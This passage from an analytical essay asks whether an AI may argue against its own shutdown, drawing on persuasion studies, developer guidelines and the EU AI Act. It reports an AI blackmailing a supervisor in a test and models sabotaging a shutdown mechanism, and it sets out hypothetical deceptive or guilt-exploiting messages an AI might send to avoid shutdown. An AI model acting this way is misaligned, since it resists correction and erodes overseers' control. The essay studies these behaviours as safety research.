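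A vastly more persuasive speaker therefore seems able to argue without manipulating. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the corrigibility clause forbids manipulation and deception but not unreliable persuasion. An AI would come close to breaking the clause if it knew its search had made her agreement almost worthless as evidence and let her rely on that agreement anyway, since it would be withholding something she plainly needed to know. But an AI like Dai's might not know that its search had this effect.

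### How persuasive AI has proved to be

Armstrong imagined an AI of unlimited persuasive power. Researchers have since measured how persuasive real systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and almost 19,000 conversations. In three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI, and they measured persuasion against a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

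The strongest human competitors were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further still. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could talk to the AI and see what it would have said in their old conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

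The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when it had to match their length and speed. It normally wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, it did no better than they did, and the average number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why. Each claim might add a little, a larger number might make it more likely that one of them suits the listener, or people might take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, the AI uses a long conversation to search for an argument that suits the listener, and S8's forty pages would be a very large search of this kind.

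The study also offers some evidence that listeners have trouble telling true claims from false ones. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (the correlation was 0.05). Listeners who heard inaccurate claims also felt they had learned as much as those who heard accurate ones. This doesn't show that people accept false conclusions as readily as true ones, but it suggests that they can't rely on noticing inaccurate claims to avoid doing so.

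In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with professional fundraisers to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI therefore influenced what people did with their money as well as what they said in surveys.

### What makes an AI persuasive, and how accuracy suffers

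Some of the same researchers had earlier studied where this persuasive power comes from. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. The models knew people's initial opinions and in some cases their age, gender and politics, but not what they felt guilty about, so the tailoring result provides little evidence about S5.

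The study included a real version of the search through 20 arguments. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 possible replies in some conditions and 20 in others, and the predictor picked the one with the largest predicted effect. Choosing from at least 12 replies made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but had no measurable effect on commercial ones. Choosing from 20 made commercial models 0.8 points more persuasive.

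These gains are far smaller than those in the numerical example. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar to give the predictor much choice, which would mean the arguments were not independent. The predictor was also imperfect, and it compared only replies written under the same instructions. The researchers expect that a search across different strategies could do better. The figure of 0.33 is therefore best understood as showing what an ideal search would do to the evidence, and present systems are some way from being able to carry one out.

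The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and found that about 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The evidence suggests that the false claims didn't cause the added persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. If so, an AI that obeyed a strict ban on deception might still be nearly as persuasive.

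### Persuasion without the forbidden methods

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro comes closer to testing Armstrong's objection. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the riskier of two investment funds. In one version, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read one-sided cards instead of using an AI. The table shows how many of the participants who initially disagreed with the AI or the cards had switched sides by the end.

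| Subject | AI told not to deceive | Cards only |
|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 46% | 31% |
| Health supplements | 41% | 46% |

On investments and public policy, instructing the AI to manipulate made no significant difference to these results. For investments, it raised the figure only from 62% to 65%. Armstrong would expect this, since the AI had nearly the same effect on people without being told to use the methods that a list would forbid. But the comparison is imperfect, because in the policy conversations 8.8% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative technique even without the instruction, compared with 30.3% with it. The AI also kept its goal secret throughout, which Christiano's test is designed to expose.

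On health, by contrast, the AI that was told not to deceive did no better than the cards, and manipulation made a clear difference, raising the figure to 55%. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it follow its instructions closely and become dull. Participants did find it repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject. The cards, which supposedly contained reviews from focus groups, were also unusually effective. These results should not reassure a hospital much, because choosing a sleep supplement has little in common with judging an audit.

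In an exploratory analysis from the same study, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while raising doubts about other people and institutions as sources of information was associated with more. These correlations don't show what caused what. If they held for overseers, S5 would be less effective than it looks, and the AI would do better to cast doubt on the auditors, as it does in S8.

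### From policy opinions to an off switch

The AI models in these studies were far from able to convince everyone of whatever they argued. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months later, an average shift of 12.9 points in policy opinions had shrunk to 1.9. Making models larger won't quickly overcome these limits. The 2025 study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points, although changes to the later stages of training could add more. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the newer ones may be more persuasive.

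To avoid a shutdown, however, an AI needs to convince just one overseer, and she has to stay convinced only until 17:00 has passed. If she is already unsure about the audit, a shift of 13 points may be enough.

None of the three studies tested a decision about shutting down an AI. They dealt with policy opinions, imaginary investments and supplements, and small amounts of money. An overseer might be harder to persuade than their participants, because she knows the speaker is an AI with an interest in the outcome, and she has a professional duty to the patients. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue. But the overseer might also be easier to persuade, because she has ten minutes, can't look everything up, and may have relied on this AI's word every day for a year. No participant had relied on the AI in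 this way, and the researchers say they don't know whether repeated conversations make it more persuasive.

The studies also didn't measure whether the AI succeeded more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers decided which side it would argue, so its success can't have depended on its choosing the better one. But questions about taxes or high-speed rail have no agreed right answer, so nobody could compare the two success rates.

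A hospital could make that comparison with invented audits. In half of them the AI would have a real fault, and in the other half the logs would have changed for some harmless reason. The AI would argue in every case that it should keep running, and the researchers would count how many overseers postponed the shutdown in each half. If 60% postponed when the AI was sound and 55% when it was faulty, its arguments would be almost useless as evidence about whether to shut it down, even if nobody could find a manipulative sentence in them.

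## Whether to forbid certain methods or all attempts to influence the decision

Forbidding an AI to lie or play on guilt does little to help a hospital if the AI's remaining arguments are almost as persuasive when the AI is faulty as when it is sound. The hospital could instead forbid the AI to try to influence the shutdown decision at all. Developers and legislators have mostly permitted disagreement and forbidden only certain methods.

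### What current rules forbid

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Under it, a model must not try to deceive or manipulate the people who oversee it, and may influence them only "through legitimate means". It may express strong disagreement with a correction through legitimate channels, but must not use illegitimate means to prevent an authorised person from pausing it. A model may therefore try to talk its overseer out of a shutdown, provided it does so fairly.

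Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This resembles the bypassing account, but "illegitimate" already implies a moral judgment, which was Wood's complaint about such definitions. The examples they give offer more guidance than the definition. A model may offer evidence and well-reasoned arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not use bribery or exploit psychological weaknesses. Askell and colleagues also suggest that a model should suspect itself of manipulation if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if it expects that person to be upset on finding out. This warning sign is close to the hidden-influence account.

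S3 fails by these standards, under which selective emphasis and technically true statements are deception when a model uses them to create a false impression. (The duty to volunteer information is weak, so an AI that had merely overlooked the handover file might not have broken the rule.) S5 also fails because, even if last year's outage is relevant, the AI mentioned it to exploit the overseer's sensitivity to blame, and she would probably be upset to learn that. S8 is harder to judge because the AI is open about its aim and may believe its argument is well reasoned, and being short of time is not a psychological weakness. Askell and colleagues also want models to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, which counts against presenting forty pages at ten to five, but they don't specify how many pages would be acceptable.

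OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes a rule about aims instead of methods. The rule forbids a model to adopt aims such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the same section, "No other objectives", also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This matters for shutdown because a supplier earns money from an AI that talks customers out of switching it off. The rule about aims doesn't depend on any account of manipulation. It excludes S3, S5 and S8 if the AI sent them to stay on. If the AI sent them purely for the patients' sake, it excludes none of them, and another rule would have to deal with the missing file.

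Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act combines several accounts of manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The ban applies to companies and other organisations, not to the AI itself. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the provider of a chatbot that might manipulate people must build in safeguards before putting it on the market, and those who use it, such as a hospital, must not bypass them.

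The guidelines distinguish banned techniques from "lawful persuasion". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a system persuades lawfully if it appeals to reason and emotions but "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds that lawful persuasion must respect individual autonomy. The requirement to explain comes from the hidden-influence account and has the same weakness. S8 looks lawful because the AI declares its aim. S5 does not, but it would come much closer if the AI gave its reason for the reminder, even if the reminder still hurt. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the neighbouring Article 5(1)(b), which bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities, also makes an exception for lawful persuasion. That article does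 not cover a dread of blame, because it applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

S3 is deceptive, but the Act bans it only if it is likely to do significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists severity, duration and reversibility among the factors to consider. Whether the Act bans S3 therefore depends on how dangerous the suspected fault is, much as Tarsney's verdict depends on what the hospital's records contain.

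The legal commentators also seem to disagree about intent. DLA Piper says no human needs to intend to deceive anyone, while Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm. If Privacy World is right, the Act would not cover an AI that learned in training to send S5, without anyone planning it. The Act's phrase "objective or effect" fits DLA Piper's reading better.

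### Rules without a definition

Anthropic's list and the EU's both draw on several accounts of manipulation, which may be the right approach if Cohen is right. He argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. In his view, people call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating someone like a machine, and the resemblance comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists features that he thinks increase the resemblance, including getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects she doesn't want and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

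S5 has nearly all of these features. S3 is less personal but hides something and has an effect the overseer wouldn't want. S8 is open, and perhaps only its length and timing are unusual. If Cohen is right, manipulation doesn't stop at any particular point between S5 and S8, so a rule has to set a boundary that the concept doesn't provide.

Barnhill and Sunstein think that a rule can work without a precise definition of manipulation. In a 2022 paper, Barnhill argues that people in applied ethics often do better to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sunstein, in a 2025 book, proposes a legal right against manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. A hospital could follow their advice without agreeing on which acts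 are manipulation. It could forbid its AI to omit anything that would make stopping easier, to consult staff records when choosing its words, or to send more than one page in the last hour.

Their advice suits laws for people better than rules for an AI. A court can settle a borderline case afterwards, and few people constantly look for the most effective thing they can legally say, but training can make an AI do that. If manipulation is a matter of degree, some permitted statements will be almost as manipulative as the forbidden ones, and an AI that was rewarded in training for persuading people will tend to use them.

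A list also cannot forbid everything that is manipulative to a certain degree, because Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts it as manipulation when someone uses non-rational influence to calm another person's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly. An AI that worded S1 gently to avoid alarming a tired overseer might be slightly manipulating her in his sense, but no hospital should want to forbid that.

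### When somebody asks the AI what it thinks

Anthropic also gives its models a chance to speak about their own retirement. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it undertakes to interview each publicly released model when retiring it, and to record any preferences the model has about how Anthropic develops and uses future models. It doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had grown attached to a model, and Anthropic took steps to do both.

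Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said it was "at peace" with its retirement and wanted to keep sharing its reflections. The company gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but don't edit. Anthropic concedes that a model's answers may depend on the context, whether it believes the interview is genuine and how much it trusts the company. A model's training may also have taught it to sound content.

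These interviews are safer than the hospital case. Anthropic asks the questions, nobody has to decide anything within ten minutes, and the company has already decided to retire the model. It also keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so it can bring the model back. The model can ask for a newsletter, but it has little chance of talking anyone out of the retirement.

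Anthropic gives a safety reason for letting models argue against their shutdown. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but it behaved much worse when the test ruled those out. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test in which a Claude 4 model read invented emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

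The tests show that silencing an AI may lead it to blackmail, but only for a model that already acts as if it wants to avoid shutdown. Letting such a model argue may make it less likely to do something worse, but it doesn't remove the motive. An AI that was indifferent to shutdown would have no reason to argue against it or to threaten anyone.

### Forbidding every attempt

The stricter position follows from Thornley's condition that an agent must leave the shutdown button alone, because Prevent covers any means of making people less likely to press it. Suppose the overseer is 95% likely to stop the AI if it sends her nothing, and 80% likely after reading either S2 or S5. If the AI sends her one of them to lower that probability, it has chosen Prevent, whether it sends S2, which is fair, or S5, which is unfair.

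Thornley also says that an agent that chooses Prevent challenges human control over the button. This doesn't describe S2 well, because an overseer who reads both sides and changes her mind has lost no control. One could therefore read the condition as forbidding only influence that weakens her control, but then somebody would have to say which methods do that, which would reopen the dispute about manipulation. The dispute doesn't arise in his formal model because the model omits most of the hospital case. In the setting of his first theorem, the agent's actions change only how likely people are to press the button, whereas the handover file in S1 also changes what happens afterwards. The model also doesn't represent whether pressing the button would be a mistake.

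The best argument for forbidding all attempts to influence the decision is that the rule leaves little room for dispute. Any message that argues for continuing breaks it, so neither an inspector nor the AI has to judge whether the overseer's guilt was warranted or whether forty pages of argument were too many. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think rules make most sense when, for example, errors are severe or there is reason to doubt that individual judgement is robust enough. Both conditions seem to apply when an AI argues about its own audit.

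A complete ban also leaves fewer loopholes for an AI to learn to exploit in training. If developers make its reward independent of whether anyone switches it off, it gains nothing by finding a method of persuasion that a list of forbidden methods would have missed. The reward has to stay independent over long periods, because Thornley's third theorem implies that, under his assumptions, agents patient enough to be useful will accept early losses to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. Such an AI could spend a year making itself hard to replace, so a rule that covered only its last ten minutes would come too late.

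Some evidence from a related problem suggests that blunt instructions help. Thorstad reports an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the figure fell to 2%. However, newer models have since replaced these, and the models in the experiment resisted by interfering with a program, not by arguing with anyone.

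### What the ban would lose

Banning attempts to influence the decision doesn't prevent the AI from influencing it. Suppose the overseer asks how the deliveries are going, the AI truthfully answers that an urgent drug is on its way to a patient, and she postpones the shutdown. If the AI was only answering her question, it obeyed the ban but still influenced her decision. An inspector would have to test the AI's intentions to distinguish this from an answer it chose in order to delay the shutdown.

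The hospital could instead forbid the AI from affecting her decision at all, even unintentionally, but the AI would then have to predict how everything it said might affect the decision and cancel out the effect. It might keep quiet about the urgent drug, or offset the news by telling her something alarming about itself. If it managed her beliefs this way to keep the probability of shutdown constant, it would be manipulating her more thoroughly than S2 does.

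The ban also blocks useful arguments, and the invented figures for the 100 hospitals give a rough idea of how many. The AI should have kept running at 30 of them. Suppose every overseer stops the AI unless it convinces her. Under a complete ban, all 100 stop it, 30 of them wrongly. If each AI may send the only argument it has written, nine of those 30 hospitals keep a sound system running, but seven of the other 70 keep a faulty one. The ban is then worth having only if running a faulty system is at least 1.3 times as bad as stopping a sound one. If each AI may search through 20 arguments, nearly all 30 sound systems keep running, but so do 61 faulty ones, and the ban is worth having even if running a faulty system is only half as bad as stopping a sound one.

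Shutting down a delivery planner that works properly makes extra work for the staff, while leaving a faulty one running could harm patients, so the ban does well on these figures. It would do badly for a system that controlled ventilators, because a needless shutdown could kill someone.

Askell and colleagues raise a different worry about strict rules. They believe that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of what it is. A model that has learned never to mention its own shutdown might also learn to hide its other disagreements, which its developers need to know about. They describe this as their current understanding, so it justifies testing for the effect but not yet rejecting the ban.

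### Limiting the ban to certain circumstances

Thorstad accepts a narrower version of Thornley's condition, under which an agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent such requests "in circumstances *C*", since different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. He also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This is clearly better for the hospital, because under Thornley's wording an AI that found the fault behind the log changes could not urge the overseer to switch it off.

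Thorstad's paper concerns existential risk, so he focuses on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He treats manipulation as a separate matter. Because no error in planning deliveries would cause such a catastrophe, this version of the condition permits all eight statements, including S7. Thorstad wasn't writing rules for hospitals, so a hospital that borrowed his idea would need to choose its own circumstances.

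If a rule forbids all attempts to influence the decision in certain circumstances, the overseer should be able to tell when it applies, and the AI should not be able to dispute that. An order to shut down meets both conditions. The rule should not depend on something the AI has to assess, such as whether the AI is faulty, because an AI that wrongly believed itself sound would treat itself as exempt.

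Thorstad has an example that suits this kind of rule. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Other things being equal, the dog would prefer to eat it, but not once its owner has asked it to let go. During the audit, an AI with similar preferences might argue against being shut down, then stop arguing when the order came. Before the order, however, it would still have a reason to discourage anyone from giving one.

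### Good arguments in the wrong place

George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that offering someone reasons can fail to respect her, even when the reasons are true and relevant and the speaker isn't manipulating her. The speaker may offer them because he distrusts her ability to gather or weigh evidence for herself, and he may intrude on her thinking. Some people would find it odd to forbid a good argument at all, because the overseer seems to have nothing to complain about if S2 is fair and respects her reason. Tsai disputes the general assumption behind this view.

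The AI in S2 might be intruding in this way. The overseer has read the audit and made up her mind, and she has ten minutes left to prepare her staff. An argument that covers both sides reopens a question she had closed and uses up time she needs. But Tsai is concerned with interference in someone's own affairs for her good. The overseer is deciding on behalf of patients, who would presumably want her to hear a decisive argument even if it was unwelcome. Tsai's point therefore supports limits on when and how insistently the AI argues, but not a ban on arguing.

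Marcia Baron's account of manipulativeness, described in the encyclopedia, also counts against going too far in either direction. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how much, when and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is trying too little, as when someone holds back helpful advice or a host lets a guest drive home drunk. An AI that knew a clock update had caused the log changes but said nothing would be a little like that host, although it would be obeying a rule that people had good reasons to make.

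### Speaking once, on request or on both sides

Several rules fall between forbidding a list of methods and requiring complete silence. One is to let the AI object once. Askell and colleagues say that even a fully corrigible AI may express disagreement before it submits. This rule would stop S6 after the first message. It would not stop S8, and the AI could still choose its single message from a thousand drafts. The rule works better with a length limit and an early deadline, so that the AI has to raise any objection when the audit begins rather than just before the decision.

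Another rule is to let the AI speak only when asked, as in Anthropic's interviews. Askell and colleagues similarly propose that a model in a professional setting might keep minor emotional reactions to itself unless somebody asks about them. The hospital would have to exempt warnings such as S1, because an overseer who doesn't know about the 40 deliveries won't think to ask about them. It could also add a fixed question to its shutdown procedure, such as "Does anything make it dangerous to stop now?" An AI might still hint that it knew something about the audit to get someone to ask. It could also leave out the handover file as easily in an answer as in an uninvited message, so the hospital would still need its list of forbidden methods.

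A third rule would require the AI to present both sides. This would rule out S3, since a fair case for stopping would mention the file. But the AI could write a weak case against itself, so a separate system could write that half instead. The rule would also do some harm when the audit was plainly right, because the overseer would have to read a case for continuing that didn't deserve her attention.

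All these rules assume that the AI's argument has to reach the overseer before 17:00, and usually it doesn't. The AI could send her only S1 and honest answers to her questions, and send its case against the audit to the auditors, who would read it after the shutdown. If they found that a clock update had changed the logs, the hospital could restart the system on Monday. This would preserve the argument without letting the AI use it to delay the shutdown. The AI could still try to mislead the auditors into restarting it, so the ban on certain methods would have to cover what it sent them too. But the auditors could take as long as they needed to check it.

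This arrangement depends on being able to undo the shutdown. If stopping the system would put lives at risk, or if the hospital meant to delete the only copy, hearing a good argument on Monday would be too late. The overseer would have to hear it before the shutdown, and most of her protection would come from a list of forbidden methods and whatever help she could get in checking the argument.
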